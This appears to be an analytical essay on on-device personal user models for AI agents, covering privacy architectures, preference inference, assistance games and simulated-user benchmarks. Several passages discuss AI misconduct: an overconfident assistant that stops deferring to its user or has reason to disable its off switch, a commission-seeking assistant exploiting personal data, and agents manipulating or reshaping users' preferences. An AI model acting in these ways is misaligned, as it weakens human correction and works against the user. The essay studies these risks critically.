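# On-Device Personal Context and the Alignment of AI Agents

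## What a private user model is and what keeping it local means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, such as searching files, sending messages or booking travel. Many agents now draw on personal context, which is information about one user, such as messages, files, screen activity, past chats and traits the agent has inferred. The agent's user model is whatever it derives from this material to guide its decisions for that user. Some developers keep the user model on-device, meaning on the user's phone or computer, so that the raw data need not reach the company that supplies the agent. Security concerns who can read the model, while alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, concerns what the agent does with it.

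Suppose Ruth, a project manager, gives an agent access to her messages, calendar, health notes and spending, and asks it to help her decide on a job offer. The new job pays a fifth more than her current one and requires travel every other week. Her messages include two years of complaints about her manager. Her calendar shows dinner with her father every Thursday. Her health notes record migraines, mostly in weeks when she travelled, and her savings would last about four months. A chatbot that knew none of this could offer little more than a checklist. Ruth's agent could point out the link between travel and migraines, which she may have missed. But it could also mention the migraines to the recruiter, or praise whichever choice she already favoured.

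### Forms of user model

A user model can take several forms, and most working systems combine more than one.

| Form | What the agent keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable records | Original items, with an index for finding them | The email in which Ruth's father asks about Thursdays |
| Text profile | A short summary in ordinary language | "Project manager, unhappy with her manager, close to her father" |
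| Inferred statements with confidence scores | Guesses, each with a number for how well the evidence supports it | "Travel brings on Ruth's migraines: 0.6" |
| Numerical embedding | A list of numbers that puts similar people or texts close together | A point near those of other users who turned down travelling jobs |
| Adapter weights | A small set of added weights that changes a language model's behaviour without retraining the whole model | Weights trained on Ruth's old emails, so that drafts sound like her |

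The forms differ most in how easily Ruth could check them. She can read a text profile and delete a wrong sentence, but she can't find and correct a wrong fact among the numbers in an embedding. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates external memory, which is stored outside the language model, from internal memory, which is stored in places such as the model's parameters. Internal memory is compact, but it has limited capacity and often needs retraining when a fact changes. A memory system is software that extracts facts from past interactions, stores them and puts them into later prompts. If Ruth's father moved to her city, a memory system could overwrite one entry, but an adapter would need retraining.

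Inferred statements go beyond anything the user wrote down. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers such statements from a person's screen and other activity. One component proposes statements from new observations, another retrieves the ones relevant to a query, and a third revises them as evidence arrives. An audit step tries to filter out information that the user would not expect the system to record. From a wedding invitation on screen, the system inferred "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, and that the user needed to buy or rent a suit with a confidence of 0.4. Each statement also has a rate at which it goes stale, since a person stays a doctoral student for longer than they spend on one software bug.

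Eighteen people then rated the statements that the system had drawn from their own email. On average, they judged about 76% of the statements accurate, and 100% of those with the highest confidence scores. The scores therefore help identify which statements are reliable, and an agent that treated every statement as fact would be wrong about its user fairly often.

### Four places to keep it

When everything runs on the device, Ruth's records, the user model and the language model all stay on her phone. No provider can read them, but anyone who unlocks the phone can, and so can malicious software with deep enough access to it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent of this kind, acknowledges that a compromised local machine exposes the same data that a compromised cloud service would.

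Running the agent locally makes it less capable. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, tested agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated apps. No model with fewer than five billion parameters completed more than 5.9% of the tasks in the easier test set, and those with fewer than two billion completed none. A 12-billion-parameter model completed 73%, but its weights alone take up about six gigabytes of the phone's memory.

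The usual alternative is to store data locally and send it to a cloud model when a task needs it. Ordinary encryption protects data on disk and on the network, but, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the text is readable in memory while the model processes it. The provider can therefore read whatever the agent sends. In the usual design, the cloud model issues a command, reads the result and picks its next command, so every email it opens for Ruth leaves her phone.

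Other designs send less. Radovič and colleagues had the cloud model write a complete program in advance, which the device then ran on the private data. The cloud received only the user's request and, if the program crashed, an error report. With one of their cloud models, this cut success on the easier test set from 81.0% to 45.8%, because a program written before anyone has seen the data cannot interpret unexpected messages. Letting the program query a small model on the device with narrow questions raised success to 60.7%. The method assumes that the request itself contains nothing private, but Ruth's request would reveal the offer she is keeping secret from her employer. *MemPrivacy* (2026) uses a small local model to replace private details with typed placeholders, and keeps the key on the device. The provider might see "health condition 1" in place of "migraine", but it would still learn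 that a health condition bears on the decision.

A hardware-isolated vault limits which software on the phone can read the data. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a sealed virtual machine that runs beside the main operating system, with a thin layer of software beneath both to keep their memory separate. Google designed it so that an attacker who takes over the operating system still cannot read the personal data inside. An assistant could query and summarise Ruth's records within the vault, and only the finished answer would pass to the rest of the phone. Running the language model inside the vault will require a future integration. According to Android's technical documentation, the main system can still deny the vault resources or shut it down, so the vault protects secrecy but not availability. A compromised system can presumably also read any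 answer that leaves the vault.

A confidential cloud is meant to give remote servers a similar property. The servers run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a region of hardware that even the machine's own operating system cannot read. Before sending anything, Ruth's phone requests remote attestation, which *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) defines as cryptographic confirmation that the expected code is running on genuine hardware in a known configuration. If these protections work, the operator can read neither her question nor the reply. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires servers to keep nothing after they respond. Other confidential clouds can store data for longer. Google plans to keep a personal memory on such servers and make it available across a user's devices, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows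 users*.

The only people who could still read the data are those who can defeat the hardware. Trusted execution environments defend against software attacks, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, so the machines still need physical security. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple accordingly lists further safeguards, including a tamper-evident ledger of every machine in the fleet.

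Real agents mix these arrangements. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) envisages one agent that handles reminders locally, plans with some help from the cloud and sends general questions off the device entirely. The word "local" can therefore mislead. Shaikh and colleagues write that all data stay on the user's device, yet their implementation used a 70-billion-parameter model on what they call secure servers. The finished user model may have been stored on the laptop, but the observations behind it had to reach the servers to be interpreted.

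### What location leaves open

Xu and colleagues give a compact statement of what a personalised agent is trying to do. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for the way of acting, $\pi$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_u(\tau) \mid Q, \hat{p}_u\right], \qquad \hat{p}_u = p(D_u).$$

Here $Q$ is the task, $\tau$ is the sequence of actions and results, and $R_u$ scores that sequence for user $u$. The agent computes $\hat{p}_u$, its estimate of the user's preferences, from $D_u$, the data it has about them. Ruth's agent can get $\hat{p}_u$ wrong by concluding from her airport photographs that she loves to travel. Its developer can also get $R_u$ wrong by measuring success as how often she comes back to chat. Moving $D_u$ from a data centre to her phone corrects neither mistake.

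Private computation also does not control what the agent discloses when it acts. In *The Future of Siri*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) imagines an agent that arranges a business dinner for six. It has read the user's messages, so it knows that one guest has an allergy and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it must query a search engine or a more capable public model, and the easiest way to do that well is to upload everything it knows about the guests. The affair can then get out even if every step of the private computation works perfectly. Ruth's agent could disclose too much in the same way when it looks up salaries or writes to the recruiter. Green adds that the difference between a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government informant is mostly prompting, perhaps with some extra training. Attestation can prove to Ruth's phone which code is running, but not that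 the code acts in her interest.

There is still a serious argument that location matters for alignment because it affects $D_u$. The essay *The Personal Context Graph* makes the optimistic case that only a model on the device will have access to the most useful facts about a person, such as money worries and trouble at home, because people would never upload them. It adds that such a model could record why someone acted as well as what they did, for example that they ordered Thai food because it was raining and their partner was working late. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong. The phone records the order and the rain, but the reason for the order is a guess. Ruth's late-night emails could equally well be explained by ambition, fear of her manager or insomnia, and a longer log of them would not show which explanation is right.

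Local storage may also affect aims indirectly. *SemaClaw* points out that an operator who never receives the profile has no incentive to make money from it. This holds for the stored profile, but less well for an agent that keeps sending queries to a search engine the same company owns.

### Preferences and real interests

Even an agent that is wholly on Ruth's side needs to know what would serve her, and the available signals can conflict. Suppose her instruction is to draft an email accepting a job offer. Last month she told the agent that she wanted a job with less travel, a stated preference that counts in favour of declining. She also opens every recruiter's message that mentions a higher salary and ignores the rest. An observer would infer from this behaviour that she prefers to hold out for more money, which is her revealed preference. Now suppose she spent a free evening reviewing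 the migraine records and her savings, and concluded that she should take the post only if the employer capped the travel at one trip a month. From here on, her "real interests" are what she would endorse after informed reflection of that kind, and "fidelity" is how closely the agent's actions serve them.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists more possible targets and finds problems with each. An agent may take instructions too literally, and a person's intentions may rest on bad information. Revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, have several defects. Many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour. People choose things that harm them, through addiction or ignorance, and people with few opportunities learn to want less. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what a person wants in situations they rarely meet. This matters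 here because Ruth has years of data on her lunch choices but almost none on changing jobs.

Informed reflection is closest to what Gabriel calls informed preferences, and his objection to those applies here too: a rational, well-informed person can still want something self-destructive. He also considers an objective standard of well-being, covering goods such as health, security and relationships. That standard would catch the self-destructive cases, but it would let someone other than Ruth decide what is good for her. The reflective standard leaves the decision with her, but nobody can directly observe what she would want on reflection, and reflecting may change the answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) stresses that people often form preferences while thinking about a new choice, so there may be no finished preference for the agent to find. *Constructive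 Alignment* (2026) concludes that if interaction with an AI helps form preferences, a system can satisfy the user by shaping what the user comes to want, and that measuring preference satisfaction will not distinguish this from good service.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a workable approach, which is to treat preferences as evidence about a person's values and not as the target. Most studies measure a stand-in for those values. In the survey's formula, $R_u$ stands for feedback that reflects the user's satisfaction or alignment with the user. Shaikh and colleagues ran a proactive assistant for five days with five people, who identified a meaningful number of its suggestions as useful; two asked to keep it afterwards. Radovič and colleagues counted correctly completed tasks. These measures are reasonable, and for small errands they probably track real interests well.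 For the job offer, they could diverge badly from Ruth's interests, since she might accept the draft email, give it five stars and regret it by spring.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish when more knowledge of a user helps that user and when it helps someone else, provided that its assumptions about the agent's aims hold, but it cannot establish which aims a given product has. In tests with simulated users, the experimenter writes the user's preferences beforehand, so the right answer is known, which is not possible in a field study. However, the results apply to an invented person who never gets tired or changes her mind. In studies with real people, researchers can check a user model against what the person says and does. They can learn the person's real interests only if they also give her time and information and then ask again, which is slow and expensive.

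Two kinds of evidence help answer who can read the user model. Engineering measurements show what a phone can run and how much capability it loses by keeping data on the device. Attack experiments show that a leak or a corrupted memory is possible under stated conditions. A failed attack may only mean that nobody has tried the right method yet. Neither successful nor failed attacks in these experiments show how often attackers succeed in ordinary use.

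Disclosure tests check whether an agent that already has personal data passes on facts that a situation does not call for. Persuasion trials can isolate the effect of personal knowledge by giving it to the AI for only a randomly chosen group of participants. They measure how much people's opinions or choices change, which may be for better or worse. Only deployed systems provide evidence from ordinary life, where the stakes are real and people can be careless. However, companies choose much of what they publish, and there is seldom a comparison group of similar people whose agent knew nothing about them.

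## Theory: what knowledge of a user is worth to a loyal and a disloyal assistant

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an assistant that works entirely for one person but does not know what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version with two players, a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward,

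$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the players' actions, and $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it observes what she does.

In an assistance game, the robot receives the same reward as the human, so it gains nothing by deceiving her, and any problems come from its ignorance. In economists' models of employers and employees, by contrast, employees have desires of their own. The robot's probabilities over $\theta$ are the theoretical counterpart of a user model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally using only these probabilities and the current state.

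The human also has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies herself, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only the items she makes herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot would infer that she favoured paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she made one of each, her own items would be worth 0.04 less, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better overall by acting slightly against her own preference.

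Most personal context was not created to teach an assistant. Ruth's calendar and purchases record what she did for her own purposes, so a few deliberate explanations from her could be worth more than a long record of her habits.

These games are hard to solve. Earlier work handled about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with roughly $10^{400}$ possible goals, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes exact planning as still too demanding for an assistant to do while running. The games are most useful as a standard of loyal behavior that real agents can at best approximate.

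### Why a confident assistant defers less

A loyal assistant should sometimes let its user overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it would have a reason to. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. If $U$ is the action's value to the human and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows it, the robot's incentive to wait is

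$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

The first term is the value the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the value it expects from acting or switching off, whichever is higher. If the human always chooses correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose Ruth's assistant has drafted an email accepting the job. Sending it is worth +1 if she wants the job and −1 if she doesn't. If the assistant puts the chance that she wants it at 80%, sending at once has an expected value of 0.6. Waiting for her to check it has an expected value of 0.8, because she would stop the email if she didn't want the job. At 99% confidence, the two values are 0.98 and 0.99, so the assistant has almost no incentive to wait.

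Now suppose Ruth is busy and makes the wrong call 5% of the time. When the assistant is 80% confident, waiting for her is still better than acting (0.75 versus 0.6). At 99% confidence, waiting is worse (0.94 versus 0.98). In this example the assistant stops deferring once its confidence passes 95%, because it then considers itself less likely than Ruth to be wrong.

An agent can be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But they warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and that an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences with a machine-learning model. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot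 will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A richer user model tends to raise an assistant's confidence and so weaken this safeguard. Even if the assistant knew Ruth's preferences perfectly, her judgement would not be redundant, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't, such as that her father fell ill this morning. The off-switch model also assumes that the robot learns about the human's preferences only from her decision, but a store of personal context is another source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, consulting those sources and then deciding.

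### What a signal is worth when the assistant can ask

The value of personal context to a loyal assistant depends heavily on what it could learn by asking. Suppose Ruth wants a new job either mainly for the money or mainly to get away from her manager. Before a deadline, the assistant must put her forward for one of two vacancies, one that pays well and one that has a good team. The right choice is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. Before reading her files, the assistant assigns a 60% chance to money being her main reason. Asking her would always lead to the right choice but take up time and attention worth 0.1, for a net value of 0.9.

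Now let the assistant consult a signal from her messages that identifies her motive correctly 95% of the time, whichever motive she has.

| What the assistant has | Value if it can't ask | Value if it can ask |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A 95% accurate signal | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| A 70% accurate signal, judged correctly | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| A 70% accurate signal, treated as 95% accurate | 0.40 | 0.71 |

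If the assistant can't ask, following the signal yields 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while guessing "money" yields only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it can ask, the signal adds much less. When the signal points to money, the probability of money rises to about 97%, and acting at once is worth 0.93, slightly more than asking. When it points to the manager, the probability of the manager is about 93% and acting is worth only 0.85, so the assistant should ask. The average is 0.92, about 0.02 more than without reading Ruth's messages.

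Misjudging the signal's accuracy reduces the assistant's value by far more than that. If the signal is 70% accurate, an assistant that knows this will ask every time, for a value of 0.9. One that treats it as 95% accurate will act without asking whenever it points to money, which happens 54% of the time, and will be wrong in more than a fifth of those cases. Its value drops to 0.71, well below that of an assistant that never opened her messages. With this policy, the signal must be about 93% accurate to match asking every time. Experiments are needed to measure how often stored memories make real assistants overconfident.

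The example favors asking, since it assumes that questions are little trouble to Ruth and that she knows the answer. If she would misjudge her own motive a fifth of the time, asking would yield only 0.5, and the same 95% signal would raise the total to 0.9. Personal context is therefore most valuable where people lack insight into themselves, as with the migraines that Ruth had not connected to travel. It is also valuable for small, frequent choices that don't merit an interruption. For a large decision on which she has a clear view, few alternatives are better than asking her.

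### The same signal in the hands of a seller

Suppose instead that the assistant earns a commission if Ruth signs for one particular job, whether or not it suits her. It can stress the salary, which works only on people who want money, or the friendly team, which works only on people who want to escape a manager. With no signal, the assistant stresses the salary and succeeds 60% of the time. With the 95% signal, it chooses the pitch that matches the signal and succeeds 95% of the time.

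The gain is large because this assistant can't rely on asking. If Ruth knew about the commission, she would have good reason to hide her motives. Without the signal, the seller would have to guess them, whereas a loyal assistant could usually ask Ruth, who would be glad to answer.

The contrast is sharper with the 70% signal, which is worthless to a loyal assistant that can ask but raises the seller's success from 60% to 70%. Overrating the signal doesn't hurt the seller, because its best policy is to follow the signal whether it is 70% or 95% accurate. This asymmetry depends on a failed pitch doing the seller no harm. A seller who risked losing Ruth's trust would have to be more careful. Real pitches are also surely less reliable than these, and persuasion trials can measure how reliable they are.

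Keeping the signal on Ruth's phone would hide it from an outside recruiter, but not from an assistant whose developer had arranged the commission.

### Why more behaviour need not reveal interests

These examples assume we know whether a signal matches Ruth's preferences, but in reality no one can look that up. Even if an assistant could predict everything she would do in every situation, it couldn't deduce from those predictions what she wants, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves.

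They treat a person's behaviour as the result of two hidden things: a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$, and for any $R$, some $p$ produces exactly that $\pi$. Ruth might be a perfect planner who wants to do exactly what she does. She might have no preferences and act as she does regardless. Or she might want the opposite of everything she appears to want and always choose the worst actions for getting it.

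Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way scientists choose between rivals, doesn't rule out the absurd ones. These are among the simplest available because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of someone's biases is long and detailed. If a sensible pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ also fits, with almost no added complexity.

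People nevertheless work out one another's wishes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Language models have probably absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing, so Ruth's assistant is unlikely to conclude that she likes having migraines. The result matters more when sensible observers disagree, as they might about why she reads recruiters' emails at midnight. Asking her doesn't entirely solve the problem, because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

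*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a well-meaning company can go wrong in this way. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user of an online platform into two parts. An impulsive part reacts to each item, and with probability $p$ (here a probability, not a planner) it moves on to the next without reflection. A thoughtful part has a limited appetite: after each item, it wants another with probability $q$. Each item has an average value $v$ while that appetite lasts and none afterwards, and it always costs the user the time $W$ that she could have spent elsewhere. The expected length of a visit and its net value are

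$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{v}{1-q} - W L.$$

Suppose $q = 0.9$, $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, so the thoughtful part wants ten items on average. With no impulsive part, she views ten items and gains 5. If the platform's content becomes more compelling and $p$ rises to 0.8, she views 14 items and gains only 1. At $p = 0.9$, a visit would last 19 items and leave her worse off by 4, so she stops visiting. A company that measured time spent would record steady improvement until she quit.

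Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so its only mistake is to treat what users choose as what they want. They also assume that the thoughtful part of the user speaks for the user, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. This assumption is reasonable when the choice is about crisps, but when it is about Ruth's job, the cautious part of her that wants to stay put may not be the part that should decide.

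### The incentive to change what the user wants

All of this treats Ruth's preferences as given. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a user's private preferences change from one round to the next. *Constructive Alignment* raises the harder problem of an assistant whose own actions change the user's preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting $\theta$ change in response to what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into an enthusiast, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new preferences. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximises his total satisfaction, scoring each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him immediately.

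Whether this counts as failure depends on which version of Bob judges it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find a flaw in each. Four of the answers are directly relevant to personal agents.

| Whose judgement counts | How it can arise | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewarding clicks or ratings as they come in | Shifting the user's tastes can pay off |
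| The user at the end | Collecting a verdict after the interaction | Any influence that wins final approval counts as success |
| The user at the start | Fitting a personal reward model once, then training on it | Old preferences persist after the user might have outgrown them |
| Every self the user could become | Requiring each of them to prefer the AI's plan to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

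The third row is the most relevant to a stored user model. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a reward model of Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging these habits, even though Charlie would later have come to question them. Updating the reward model periodically may not help, because by then Charlie may repeat the preferences the chatbot has reinforced.

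Under such an incentive, the highest-scoring strategies involve influencing the user, though a particular assistant may not have learned one, and its developer may not have trained it on that score. Personal context could make such a strategy easier to find because it records which arguments and moods have influenced this user before. An agent whose developers reward it for predicting its user is also under a subtler pressure, since it can improve its predictions by making her more predictable.

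### Proposals for people who change

Several papers from 2026 try to include changes in the user's preferences in the AI's goal. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences in layers, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. It proposes judging an AI's effect on these preferences by whether the user would endorse the changes on reflection and whether they came about without manipulation. This standard allows good advice, which a ban on all influence would rule out. It leaves open how to check for endorsement, since the assistant may have influenced the user's reflection too.

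Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry that a faithful assistant could hold people back. In their model, the assistant keeps a running estimate $M$ of the user's values $V$, and its influence pulls the user towards that estimate:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t, \qquad \Delta V_{\text{AI}} = \alpha\,(M_t - V_t).$$

Here $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates and $\alpha$ is how strongly it influences the user. Because $M$ averages over the past, it always trails behind a person who is changing. Suppose that the user is also learning, at rate $w$, from circumstances that change at a steady speed $c$. If social influence and random variation are left aside, the equations imply that her values eventually settle at a distance

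$$\frac{c}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

behind her circumstances. With no assistant, the distance is $c/w$. If the assistant's pull is four times its rate of updating, the distance is five times as large. The model also produces what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. The user goes on relying on the assistant as long as the two agree, even when both have lost touch with the world around them.

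Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the strength of alignment should adapt to circumstances. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a more strongly aligned assistant pulls its user harder towards her old values. An assistant could instead bring her new evidence or point out that she seems to have changed. The model also assigns each community a best set of values for its circumstances, though they say they intend no ethical claim. Still, the warning applies to any agent that decides what to show Ruth based on who she was two years ago.

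Other proposals change when developers measure success. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that approval in the moment is a poor guide to a user's long-term benefit. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asks companies to offer an optional mode optimised for later outcomes, such as less regret and more progress towards the user's goals. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

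These are sensible improvements on instant ratings, but the work of Carroll and colleagues suggests that they have a limit. Measuring over a longer period exposes the delayed harms of bad influence, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait, but it also gives an AI time to influence people in slower and more elaborate ways. An assistant that developers reward for reducing Ruth's regret could help her choose well, or it could choose badly and then persuade her that the choice was fine. She has the right to overrule the coach, but that helps only when she notices that something is wrong.

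### The guardian angel argument

Gwern Branwen's essay *Guardian Angels* (2026) makes the boldest case for deep personal models. Gwern, who has founded a start-up to build such agents, argues that ordinary chatbots serve the interests of the companies that own them and have one bland personality for everybody. A "guardian angel" would instead be a language model trained to emulate one person's personality, values and preferences. Ruth's would learn continuously from her messages and corrections. It would direct other agents on her behalf and leave her to make the few decisions it couldn't predict.

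The essay gives good reasons to prefer this to a chatbot with a short profile. A correction would change the model's weights, so Ruth wouldn't have to repeat it in every session. The agent would also choose questions by how much it expected to learn from the answers. Under favourable conditions, error falls exponentially with the number of well-chosen questions, but only as the inverse square root of the number of randomly collected examples. Gwern doesn't share the optimism of *The Personal Context Graph* about ever longer logs, because daily life is repetitive and a record of it soon stops being informative about deeper preferences. Gwern is also sceptical of home hardware and expects these agents to run in a confidential cloud.

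The essay's central premise is that such an agent is trustworthy because it shares its user's values "by definition", so if the emulation is complete, you can trust it "as much as you trust yourself". But this definition doesn't show that training on Ruth's emails produces a guardian angel. Such training rewards a model for predicting what she would write, which a skilled con artist can also do without sharing her values. The essay's own remark about chatbots, "Just because the AI understands, doesn't mean it cares", applies equally to a model that understands only Ruth.

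If the emulation is faithful, however, it copies Ruth's behaviour, which combines her wants with her mistakes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it reproduces $p(R)$ without separating $p$ from $R$. This avoids their problem, but it also reproduces the Ruth who reads recruiters' emails at midnight, and runs her all day across many tasks. Gwern wants the agent to match the user's output "but with higher quality". To improve on Ruth's decisions, the agent must distinguish her mistakes from her aims, which it can't do from her behaviour alone.

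Emulating someone is also different from serving them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that watches people and learns that they want coffee in the morning. The robot should fetch coffee for them, not want some for itself. An assistant that emulated Ruth might pursue her ambitions as its own, whereas one built on an assistance game would treat them as evidence about how to help her.

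Gwern's best reply is that the agent can ask. The essay appeals to assistance games here, treating the user as an authority the agent can consult whenever it is unsure, and says that an agent which never asks must be misaligned, badly calibrated or incompetent. The example of the two vacancies supports this reply, since asking made up for most of what the assistant didn't know. However, asking depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and Gwern expects the number of questions to fall over time to a few hard ones a day. To estimate uncertainty, the essay proposes training several copies of the model and checking where they disagree. That should catch gaps in the data, but it would be less likely to catch a mistake that all the copies had learned from the same emails.

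*Guardian Angels* requires only that an agent's values drift slowly enough not to matter much within one lifetime, and doesn't claim to solve alignment in general. Its principles also forbid manipulating the user and call for helping her to develop her ideals, which partly answers the worry about anchoring. These are design requirements, and in the summer of 2026 Gwern was only beginning to explore a prototype, based on about a gigabyte of text. The argument shows why an agent that learns from one person and answers to nobody else could be more faithful than a general chatbot, but not that learning to imitate that person is enough.

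### Bounds on personalisation

Even an assistant completely loyal to Ruth would leave out everyone else. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, share Gwern's complaint that current training imposes a few people's tastes on everyone. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the feedback data. They accept that personalised models could serve people whom this process ignores, but find that many of the benefits carry a matching risk. A more useful model can make its user dependent on it, and a model that adapts to her values can reinforce her biases, which could divide a society if it happened across millions of users.

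They distinguish between adapting to a person's style, remembering facts about them and adopting their values. Most of the benefits in Ruth's case require only remembering facts. An assistant can connect her migraines with her travel without sharing her politics or her opinion of her manager. The risks to other people come mainly from adopting the user's values, which *Guardian Angels* treats as essential.

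Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. Governments would set limits that no one could remove, companies could add their own restrictions, and users would adjust the model within what remained. A later version, *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment*, appeared in a journal in 2024. Gwern argues nearly the opposite, that a guardian angel should be as profane or heretical as its user and that the user's ethics are no business of the developer. That is attractive when the alternative is a company's idea of good manners, but much less so if Ruth wants help deceiving the recruiter or frightening a colleague, because a perfectly loyal agent would help her do so more effectively.

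On-device storage makes this disagreement harder to settle. A government could require companies to build limits into a model before it reaches Ruth's phone. But if she ran an openly available model on her own computer, she could retrain it to remove those limits, and the privacy that protected her records from the company would also hide the change from a regulator.

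## Tests with simulated users: what stored context improves and what it worsens

In theory, an assistant may trust weak evidence about its user too much. Most experiments on whether real language models do this have used simulated users.

### How the tests work

The researcher starts with a profile of a simulated user, usually written with a language model's help. The user might be a 67-year-old man whose prostate cancer is in remission. Models then act out conversations between this user and a chatbot, or the researcher condenses the profile into a few lines of memory. The assistant under test answers a new question with and without this stored context. If the question has fixed options, the researcher counts the correct choices. For free-form advice, a second language model usually judges each answer against the full profile and a scoring guide.

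Since the question and the assistant stay the same, a consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from the context. The researcher can also give a simulated user a false belief or a hidden illness, which would be unethical or impractical with real users.

But simulated users differ from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing the user with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike than the real people, volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. As judges, models often gave higher ratings than people did. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

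These findings matter most when a simulated user replies to the assistant. Most of the tests below use fixed text instead, but the people in them are still invented, so nobody can ask them a year later whether the advice was good.

### Where memory clearly helps

Stored context most clearly helps models infer preferences that a user has never stated. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around 1,000 invented people with more than 20,000 preferences, most of them only implied. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to polish an email that mentions what they like to eat. Much later, the user asks for a suggestion, and the model must choose between four reasonable replies, only one of which suits them.

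The leading models of 2025 chose correctly 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Jiang and colleagues then trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to reason about these histories, and it reached 53%. A version that condensed each history into a short, readable memory reached 55% while reading one-sixteenth as much text. This is encouraging for on-device agents, which have little room for long histories.

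Those scores do not show how much the history helped, but Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, ran the same benchmark with no history. One Qwen model scored 45% without the history and 57% with all of it, while a DeepSeek model scored 26% without it and about 52% with all of it. The Qwen model's 45% is surprisingly high, which suggests that a model can answer some of the questions from the wording of the options or from what people generally tend to like. *FinPerMA* (2026), a newer benchmark, has less of this problem. Seven models scored 18% to 27% on it without a history and 41% to 47% with one.

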